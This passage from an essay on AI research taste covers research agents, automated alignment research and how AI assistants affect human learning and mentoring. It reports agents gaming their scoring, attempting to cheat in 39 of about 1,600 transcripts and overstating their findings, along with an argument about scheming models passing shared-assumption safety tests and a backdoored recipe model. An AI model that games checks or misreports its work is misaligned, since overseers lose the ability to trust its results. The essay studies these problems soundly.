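They then tested whether a model could predict a project's next decision from its first one, two or three decisions. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 on how closely it matched what the researchers had done. The table shows the predicting model's average score with each kind of written guidance. All the guidance was drawn from the same 19 other projects.

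| Guidance | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Lessons from the final papers | 1.33 |
| Lessons from the code histories, in scrambled order | 1.35 |
| Lessons from the code histories, in the real order | 1.62 |

On average, lessons from the papers did not help, and lessons from the histories helped only when the decisions were in their real order. This is the most direct evidence so far that records of the work contain something about judgment that papers omit. Gong and colleagues also trained a small model on the histories, first by having it imitate the researchers' decisions. Rewarding it for matching those decisions then raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51.

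The score counts whatever the researchers did next as the right answer, even if that step wasted a month. All the projects ended in a paper at a competitive conference, so the data include abandoned steps but no abandoned projects. A code history shows what changed, but often not why. For the Go program, it might have shown one new line of code forbidding moves at the edge, while the mentor's reason for it would have been in a chat message, if it was written down at all.

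None of these studies trained a model on chat logs, lab journals or mentors' comments, so any claim about what such records could teach is an inference. They would probably be the closest substitute for sitting beside a mentor, because they can contain the trainee's proposal, the mentor's objection and the result of the next experiment. Most of what they record would be relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which people could write down but usually don't.

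Mentors could supply enough training data. A mentor who writes ten substantial comments a week to each of five trainees would write 2,500 in fifty weeks, so three such mentors would produce more examples in a year than the 6,000 pairs Wen and colleagues used for training. The examples would be less clear-cut, though, because most comments have no measured result attached. A model trained on comments alone might therefore learn to predict what the mentor would say, including the mentor's mistakes, as a trainee can. Privacy is another obstacle, since trainees may not want a permanent record of their worst ideas, and mentors may be less frank if they know a company will train on what they write.

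### The short record in alignment

Alignment has a short record and few settled outcomes, which limits all of these methods. They can work much as they do in other fields when a question has a measurable answer, such as which of two jailbreaking techniques succeeds more often, but not when the question is which possible failure of a future system deserves study now.

Tong and colleagues trained a judge on computer science and it improved in physics and mathematics, which they would take as evidence that judgment transfers. But they tested it against citations in each field, so the result shows only that different communities cite papers for somewhat similar reasons. Goel and colleagues argue that rubrics work even in fields such as medicine where a model cannot learn by trial and error. Their approach fits alignment better, but rubrics drawn from alignment papers would teach a model the field's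 current standards and could not show whether those standards are good.

One of the researchers behind TASTE (Baig and colleagues) is also cautious about transfer. A critic feared that the benchmark would help Anthropic train models with better research taste in general. The researcher replied that it was unclear how far training on one hard-to-check kind of research would carry over to others, and thought that models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy.

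Training could also make a young field's mistakes last longer. Even after researchers change their minds about a research program, as Nanda did about fully reverse-engineering neural networks, the old papers and comments would outnumber the new ones in the training data for some time.

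## The judgment of AI agents doing research

A research agent carries out research steps by itself for hours or days, so it has to act on its own judgment. It picks an experiment, runs it, reads the result and picks another, many times before a person checks its work. Poor taste can therefore waste a week of computing. But an agent can try far more ideas than a person, and on some problems this makes up for poor taste.

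### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test of how well its AI model, Claude, makes small research decisions. Anthropic took sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before the session got back on track. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

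Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 72%. But the test put the researchers at a disadvantage, because Anthropic had picked moments when they chose badly. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison, and uses the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

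A footnote reports what happened at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it was not simply favoring models. The two results together suggest how far a researcher should hand over such decisions. Suppose every decision is of one of these two kinds, and a fraction w are detours. A model that made all the decisions would beat the researcher in a share of cases equal to

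0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

which exceeds one half only if w is above 0.68. The researcher would have to be going astray more than two-thirds of the time. Real sessions also contain many ordinary moments that Anthropic left out, but the models look more useful here as a second opinion than as a replacement. The researcher then has to recognize which suggestions are good, and that takes taste too.

The judge also knows how the work turned out, which complicates the results. A researcher who checks the most likely cause of a crash first has chosen well, even if the cause turns out to be something else. Hindsight makes the researcher's choices look worse in the detours and better in the strong moments, so the footnote's check does not remove this bias. The bias should affect all the models in much the same way, though, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone.

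### Predicting what researchers did next

Other tests compare an agent's choices with those of researchers who worked on the same problem. For *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) used 152 papers that a leading machine learning conference had chosen for talks. They gave an agent the earlier work behind each paper and a general direction, and asked it to propose ideas. Separately, they gave it the researchers' real idea and asked for an experimental plan, then gave it the real findings and asked for a paper. A model scored each output against a checklist drawn from the original paper, with 1 meaning a complete match.

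The agent's best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, its plans 0.36 and its written papers 0.65. Its best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method. About 78% of its ideas mainly combined pieces of the papers it had read. In a sample of 20 that the researchers checked by hand, 17 of the agent's ideas were such combinations, and none of the human ideas were. Si and colleagues ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because that model's training data predated the papers, so a current model might do better.

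A low score doesn't prove poor taste, because a good idea that the researchers never had would score nothing. An informal test on alignment research in July 2026 had the same problem. It hid all but the main experiment in each of four papers, and seven models made up to 64 proposals each for what was missing. The models together found all eight hidden results for one paper and two of seven for another.

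In the harder paper, researchers trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with some poisonous fish recipes. The model behaved well unless a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The researchers then examined a separate training technique, and the five results that none of the evaluated models found all concerned that technique. The evaluated models proposed sensible alternatives, such as making the fish recipes harmless and the others poisonous, but got no credit for them. Connecting the finding to another technique may have been the best judgment in the paper, or the researchers may already have been interested in that technique.

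Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers when both had 64 proposals, although four papers are too few to rank models. On one paper, Fable 5 found about half of the hidden experiments, but an agent with 64 proposals still has to decide which to run.

### When a score decides

An agent needs less taste if it can test ideas easily and trust the score. When Anthropic had models speed up a piece of training code, the average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x on the same code.

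Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave nine Claude agents a harder problem, which was how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap it recovers:

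(result − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would score 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look better than they are. They used 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 112. They could also build on the researchers' code and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some used repeated submissions to raise their scores without solving the problem, for example by keeping the luckiest of many runs or working out correct answers from changes in the score. On other datasets, they exploited accidental patterns. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

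The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to test a method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method had scored 0.78 earlier, but here it gained half a point, which could easily have been noise. They suspect they had not adapted it well enough, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

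People had chosen the problem, built the scoring system, and given each agent a different broad direction. Without the different directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and improved more slowly. They also did worse when they had to follow more detailed guidance, such as a fixed workflow or a prewritten list of specific ideas. When free to plan their own work, they ran quick tests of an idea's main assumption before committing to it, as Chan advises newcomers to do.

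Wen and colleagues doubt that the agents needed taste, and suggest that diversity may be enough. This could be true because agents can test many more ideas than a person can. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of working. A researcher who tests three ideas a year, as Olah describes, has a 6% chance of finding one that works. An agent that tests 150 has a 95% chance, since 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95. This holds only if the ideas are different enough to fail for different reasons and the score reliably identifies the one that works.

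In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten known failures, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model in runs of about half an hour, for up to 48 hours. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

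Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not revise an idea after seeing its results. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But this compares the best of more than 150 attempts with the average of a few single attempts. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

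More surprisingly, when Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, the scores were similar. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Broad directions had helped in April, so the newer agents may have been better at choosing directions, or the survey of earlier work that they all read may have given them enough guidance. The problems were also well studied and had known remedies, and the agents succeeded mostly by improving approaches that researchers already favored. For sycophancy, the habit of giving in to users, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique.

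The team tried to prevent cheating by keeping some tests out of the agents' reach and having a model check their code. Anthropic still found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. It thinks it caught most of them, because the agents' written reasoning usually revealed the attempt, but warns that future models' reasoning might not.

### Open-ended questions

Agents can do poorly even with a measurable goal. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, and the agents overstated their findings in their write-ups. Owen and Bye set a much higher standard than Wen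 and colleagues, who compared their agents with a week's tuning of older methods. Most researchers who tried to invent a training method would probably fall short of that standard too.

Taste matters most when the agent must also decide what would count as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers like conference submissions.

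The agents handled the engineering without help, repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the researchers' early ideas, but the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents made mistakes in deciding what to drop and what to keep. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work. It had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data, and one grader called the conclusion "a huge leap".

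The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small or badly designed experiments, then stuck with weaker ones. Such experiments can hide a real effect, just as a poor setup can hide a crystal's high Q. Checkhov, by contrast, would adjust his apparatus for days before he believed a low reading.

The agents did this even though they had sent their drafts to AI reviewers and received good advice. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

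Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to produce a paper, even if they found nothing worth publishing. The study covered only two questions. Some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Giving the agents six days may seem unfair when the original researchers had spent months on their papers, but both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol later tried the question about tables and made many of the same mistakes, though it used up its budget in just over two days.

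### What people still decide

Companies' records of their own work show a similar division. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often at researchers' tasks between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and very little of it was high-level planning. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause.

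These figures are hard to interpret. An intervention could correct the whole approach or supply a missing detail about the computing setup. The amount of text is also a poor measure of planning, since important decisions can be stated in very few words. The mentor's advice about the Go program took about fifty words, while the code for the three experiments might have run to thousands of lines.

In the experiments, agents given a fixed goal and a quick, trustworthy score were good at choosing the next experiment, working out from the logs why a run failed, and improving a known method. They could often suggest a better step to a researcher who was going astray. They were much less reliable at deciding how much evidence was enough to end a line of work, or when to abandon an approach and start over. Baig and colleagues found a similar weakness in judging proposals, where even the best model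 predicted researchers' clear preferences only 60% of the time.

People still mostly choose the problem, define success and decide whether a result matters outside the test. Anthropic thinks people are, for now, better than AI at picking important problems, deciding which findings to believe and recognizing when to give up on an approach. It also argues that AI's weakness here may not slow its progress for long, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The argument is fairly convincing for work on making models more capable, but less so for alignment, where researchers often can't see what has broken.

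### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could fail disastrously even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They imagine a company using each generation of agents to study whether the next is safe. Agents and people use all the research to estimate the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

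That estimate depends on judgments that people make badly and cannot easily check. One is how much indirect measures such as honesty tests reveal about a very capable model. Another is how to combine many results that could all be wrong for the same reason.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten reassuring papers that share an assumption. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and a safe model always passes a paper's test while a scheming one passes half the time. If the ten tests are independent, a scheming model passes them all about once in 1,000 times, so after ten passes the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false and that every model would pass regardless. A scheming model then passes all ten tests with probability

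0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming after ten passes is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Another hundred papers that relied on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training agents to win human approval leaves the errors people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes people would not think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that lets a model recognize that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to review. Eventually some of the agents' arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

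The first clear sign of such an error could be a deployed model doing serious harm, so agents would have to make these judgments well the first time. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check, but would struggle to tell whether the skill carried over. They could also divide a difficult judgment into easier parts for people to check. Some parts would still require judgment, though, and existing methods do not cover how to recombine uncertain answers that may share errors.

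The experiments support some of these worries. Wen and colleagues did not foresee how their agents would game the scoring, and agents working separately tended to converge on the same approaches. The researchers found both problems, but they had scores, hidden tests and readable logs to help them.

Chen and colleagues answer Bowkis and colleagues directly, and theirs is the best reply. For the failures they studied, an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on a fallible person's judgment. A company could automate this measurable part of alignment and leave its researchers more time for the rest. Anthropic has tried something close to having one generation of models align the next. It had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found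 a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is a good reason to automate work on known, measurable failures, but someone still has to make the hardest judgment, which is whether good scores on the available tests mean that the model is safe. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Researchers can now study how often reviewers would miss agents' errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with an agent's help, tries to find them.

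## What people learn when they work with an AI assistant

The people who will have to judge research done by AI agents are now learning to do research with AI assistants. An assistant might teach them some of the judgment they would otherwise learn from a mentor. It might also make so many of their decisions that they never learn to make good ones themselves. Most of the relevant experiments study other kinds of skilled work, where it is easier to tell who has learned something.

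### Learning from the best support workers

The best evidence that an assistant can pass on expertise comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gradually gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3, an early language model. The tool's developer had trained it on past conversations labeled with outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and had given more weight to conversations by top performers. During each chat, the tool suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore.

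Top performers did things that are hard to put in a manual. For example, they asked more questions before offering a solution, so they spent less time solving the wrong problem. The tool could learn this from examples, so nobody had to write it down as a rule.

*Generative AI at Work* found that workers with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more. New workers who had the assistant from the start were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. The most skilled fifth did not speed up significantly, and their solution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that an assistant can disrupt the best workers.

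Beginners could improve this much by copying suggestions without learning anything. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during software outages, when the tool gave no suggestions. Workers still finished these chats faster than they had before getting the tool. They were only slightly faster after one month with the tool but clearly faster after three, as one would expect if they were learning. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month, and not among those who had often ignored them.

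Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, and the chats during outages may have been about different problems. The researchers could measure only how long those chats lasted, and a short chat can leave the problem unsolved. The workers who followed suggestions may also have been more eager to learn. Still, the tool plausibly taught them something, because the coaching they otherwise got was poor. Managers reviewed a few conversations a week and often just told workers to be quicker. The tool suggested what to say next while the customer was still waiting, which is closer to a mentor commenting on the current experiment.

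Research gives a learner far less feedback than customer support does. A support worker handling two problems an hour sees fifteen outcomes in a working day, as many as Olah's doctoral student sees in five years. The developer used the same outcomes to choose which conversations the tool should imitate. Half of all chats were about payroll, taxes or account access, so a worker soon met a similar problem again. The tool made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, and that would be the case for many research problems. An AI research assistant that gives advice anyway will have learned from weaker signals, such as citations or other people's opinions, and a trainee might follow its advice for a year before finding out that it was wrong.

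### When the assistant does the difficult part

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when an assistant can do a beginner's whole task. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

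The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Shen did the work as a fellow, gives averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a slightly larger gap.) They were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned to find them.

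Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had it find errors or check the code, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65 |
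| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. The twelve in the first three rows averaged 33%, so the whole loss came from half of the group. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The groups are also tiny. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and gave the quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would learn over a month-long project.

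*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practiced mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and another used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only traditional resources such as their textbook.

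KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that for every 100 practice problems that students without AI solved, those with the plain chatbot solved 148 and those with the tutoring version, which gave hints, solved 227. On a later test without AI, the plain chatbot's users scored 17% lower than students who had practiced alone, and the tutoring version's users scored about the same as those students. A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought that the students without AI were doing worst.

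Other courses have had somewhat better results. *Beyond Access* (2026), a four-week study of a statistics course, compared students who could use a language model freely with students who used the same model after learning to ask for hints, reason through each step and check the answers. Students who worked in the guided way tended to do better on quizzes taken without AI, although their practice scores were not consistently higher. The study was not fully randomized, and the result depends on sorting students by how they behaved. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that an assistant can help when teachers design it for learning.

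### After the assistant is switched off

Experienced people might also lose judgment they already have. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four centers introduced the tool and the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

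These doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so they probably didn't forget how to recognize an adenoma in three months. They may have searched less carefully. Zhou cites another study in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance over the screen when they used such a tool. But she points out that the patients differed between the two periods, and that the study did not report how long these doctors spent looking.

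A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of an AI tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The tool helped them while they used it, but the increase from the first period to the third disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

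The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study, because its experienced doctors did no better with the tool and so may never have come to rely on it, and three of the seven beginners performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. But there is little evidence that AI erodes established expertise, and better evidence that it can keep beginners from learning. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that AI erodes expertise in only one study, the Polish one.

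Beginners can also learn a lot from seeing correct answers. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), people practiced diagnosing cancer on 15 cases and then continued alone. Those who had full AI help during practice were right about 88% of the time afterwards, compared with 78% for people who never had help. A group that saw only highlighted nodules and an estimated probability of cancer during practice reached 82%.

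How closely people follow an assistant therefore does not determine whether they learn. The support workers who followed it most closely seem to have learned the most, while the programmers who let it write all their code learned little. A support worker who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and soon has to help a similar one. In the diagnosis experiment, each case the AI marked was an example of something people would have to recognize later. A programmer who pastes in a working solution sees only that it works, and misses the errors that would have shown her why. Assistance seems least harmful when learners can see why an answer is right, or what follows from it, and then have to handle a similar case. This pattern comes from a handful of very different studies, so it could easily be wrong in places.

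Research trainees increasingly have assistants that can do the whole task. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel (2026) describes a model that wrote, debugged and launched a set of experiments in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. The work would have taken him or a student a day or two. Prospective students have started sending him drafts, and he would bet that a model had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. He may be wrong about particular drafts, but a student who worked that way would have a finished paper and still be in the same position as the programmers who delegated everything.

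### Better projects and better judgment

Suppose the trainee studying the Go program asks an assistant which of her three experiments to run, and it tells her to look at the moves first. This excellent advice saves her a week and improves the project, whether or not she learns to think of it herself. The same is true of a mentor's advice, but she sees her mentor perhaps once a week and has to make dozens of decisions alone in between. An assistant is available for all of them, so she may never have to practice making them herself.

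To find out whether she has learned anything, someone would have to test her later, without the assistant and on a different project. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) recommends that studies of AI and skill measure unassisted performance after a delay and include tasks unlike the ones people practiced on.

Developers of AI research mentors have mostly measured things other than what users learn. Kumar, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built METIS, an assistant meant to take undergraduates from a first idea to a conference paper. It works out which stage a student has reached, searches the literature and checks the proposed methods. Three AI models judged its answers to 90 invented questions against those of general assistants. They preferred METIS to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71% of comparisons and to GPT-5 in 54%, though the margin over GPT-5 could easily be luck. AI models playing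 students also rated how clear and practical the advice was.

Fifty people tried METIS, each typically for about 24 hours in total, and rated its helpfulness 4.22 out of 5. Nine in ten said they would use it again. The study had no comparison group, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only stand-ins for what students learn over time. Students in Turkey solved far more practice problems with a chatbot but learned nothing extra from it, so high user ratings are weak evidence of learning.

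Two other systems have similar limits. *GUIDE* (2025) describes a system that advises on research ideas and experimental designs, and compares the system's ratings with reviewers' decisions to accept or reject the papers. That comparison measures the system's judgment, and only against reviewers' opinions. In *AI Mentors for Student Projects*, Aher, Schmucker and colleagues (2025) built software to find problems in computer science students' project proposals early, and tried it in a first study with 36 users.

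By far the largest trial, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), measured whether researchers acted on an AI's advice. The team took 31,020 preprints from early 2024 and, for a random half, emailed the researchers a link to AI feedback on their paper. Over the next month, those researchers posted 12.55% more revised versions than the control group, which received no email. Few people revise a preprint in any given month, so the increase was 0.005 revisions per paper, or about one for every 200 papers. Many recipients probably never opened the link, and the effect on those who read the feedback may have been larger. But some may have revised simply because the email reminded them of their paper. The trial did not test whether anyone's next project was better.

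An assistant could give trainees practice if they used it differently. Nanda tells trainees to predict a mentor's answer before asking, and a trainee could do the same with an assistant. A developer could make the assistant withhold its opinion until she has given her own, and offer less help as she improves, as a mentor does in cognitive apprenticeship. But she would learn to predict the model's taste, and in TASTE even the best model was a poor guide to experienced researchers' preferences.

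It may be more promising for the trainee to choose the experiments and the assistant to run them. If an assistant can do two days' work in fifteen minutes, a trainee who predicts each result beforehand could test her judgment many more times a year. The feedback would come from the experiments, so she would not be copying anyone's opinion. This works only for questions that a quick experiment can answer, and only if she reads the results closely enough to notice when, for example, the program is always playing in the corner.

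Researchers could compare these uses by giving some trainees an assistant that answers at once and others an assistant that first asks what they would choose. Months later, all the trainees would judge unfinished projects without AI. It might be hard to keep them from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, after stricter warnings.

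### Many trainees and a few models

Even good advice could harm a field if everyone receives the same advice. Suppose thirty trainees each choose one of twenty promising directions at random. The number of directions that at least one of them explores will average

20 × (1 − 0.95^30) ≈ 15.7

If twenty of the trainees ask the same model and take its first suggestion, while the other ten still choose at random, the average falls to about 8.6. Each trainee who takes the suggestion may be choosing sensibly, since it may be the best of the twenty directions, but the field still leaves more than half of them unexplored. If the model is wrong, all twenty trainees make the same mistake.

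Trainees who work with AI assistants may come to choose similar research problems, since AI research agents have tended to converge when left to choose their own directions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that less skilled customer support workers began to write more like skilled ones when they used an AI assistant. Such convergence is welcome in customer support, where the skilled workers' methods demonstrably solve more problems, but less so in research, where nobody is sure whose methods are best. Neither finding directly measures how trainees choose research problems.

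Human mentors also make their trainees alike. But mentors often disagree, so trainees with different mentors end up working on different things. A model that gives consistent answers, normally a virtue, would lead many trainees to work on the same things.

Trainees and developers can make an assistant's suggestions more varied. A trainee can ask for twenty directions instead of one, or tell the model about her unusual skills, and a model that advises well should then give her different suggestions than it gives other people. A developer could start each trainee with a different broad direction, as Wen and colleagues did with their agents. But these remedies depend on someone wanting variety, and a trainee who needs a paper within three months may prefer the safest suggestion.

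Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a slower danger, that the tool will have fewer new answers to pass on if the best workers stop coming up with their own. The most skilled support workers followed its suggestions more and more, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations, which were also used to train later versions of the tool. The researchers saw no sign of this danger during their study, since workers who received later versions benefited just as much at first. In research it could take much longer to notice, because a field can keep publishing competent work for years after it stops finding new problems.

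### People without a mentor

These comparisons matter most to people who could have a good mentor, but most people who want to learn alignment research cannot get one. Programs such as MATS turn away most applicants, and if assistants lead to fewer chances to work with experts, more people will have to learn without a mentor. Many of them would realistically get no comments on a first proposal without an assistant. An assistant is also more patient than a busy researcher, and a beginner may find it easier to show it a bad idea.

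The trial of feedback on preprints partly supports this argument. Wang and colleagues found that feedback significantly increased revisions, by about 20%, among authors early in their careers, authors with few widely cited papers, and teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries. The estimates for more established authors and for teams with a member in an English-speaking country were small and could have been zero. Perhaps people who already had colleagues to criticize their drafts had less use for an AI's criticism. But the trial measured only whether authors revised, and established authors may have been better at recognizing comments they could safely ignore.

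Beginners lack that ability. In customer support, less skilled workers gained the most from AI, but Shen and Tamkin mention a 2024 experiment by Otis and colleagues that found the opposite among small business owners in Kenya. AI business advice improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened them for the others. Running a business is more like research than customer support is, because the owner has to decide which problem to work on and which suggestions to take. If AI research assistants have the same effect, people who already have some taste will benefit most.

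An assistant may also work best alongside human mentors. *Employee–AI collaboration empowers mentor networks to enhance employee creativity* (Li, Yu and Yin, 2026) surveyed 523 employees of Chinese companies. Employees with closer ties to their mentors reported gaining more tacit knowledge from them, and the link was stronger among those who worked more with AI. The employees rated all of this themselves, so the survey does not show that AI caused the difference. AI may have answered routine questions and left mentors more time for difficult ones, or keen employees may have made more use of both AI and their mentors.

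Rules for how an AI assistant is used can make up for part of what someone learning alone lacks. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, attributes its encouraging results to strict rules. The AI could not supply answers, had to focus on strategy and reflection, and had to refer some situations to a person. A beginner in alignment research could set similar rules for her own use of an assistant, and could check much of its technical advice with a small experiment. She would have more trouble checking its advice about which failure of future AI systems to spend the next three years studying, because no experiment will settle that in time and she has no mentor to tell her when the assistant is wrong.

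## How AI assistants change the supply of mentoring

A trainee who would rather learn from a person than from an AI assistant still needs a person willing to teach her. Experts teach for many reasons, including kindness and the hope of good colleagues, but trainees have also done useful work for them in return. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) quotes an anonymous respondent's story of a young mathematician whose first paper came about because an older graduate student needed someone to do simple, tedious calculations that extended his earlier results. The younger one got a research project, learned a lot, and had a mentor for the rest of the doctorate. The respondent added that the task would not be hard for an AI.

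With today's assistants, the older student might have finished the calculations in an afternoon without asking for help, and neither of them would have known what they had missed.

### Paying for training with work

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to pay to teach a worker skills she could use elsewhere, because a rival can then hire her. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that firms get around this by having juniors bring in revenue while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts, so it recovers the cost of training her before she can leave.

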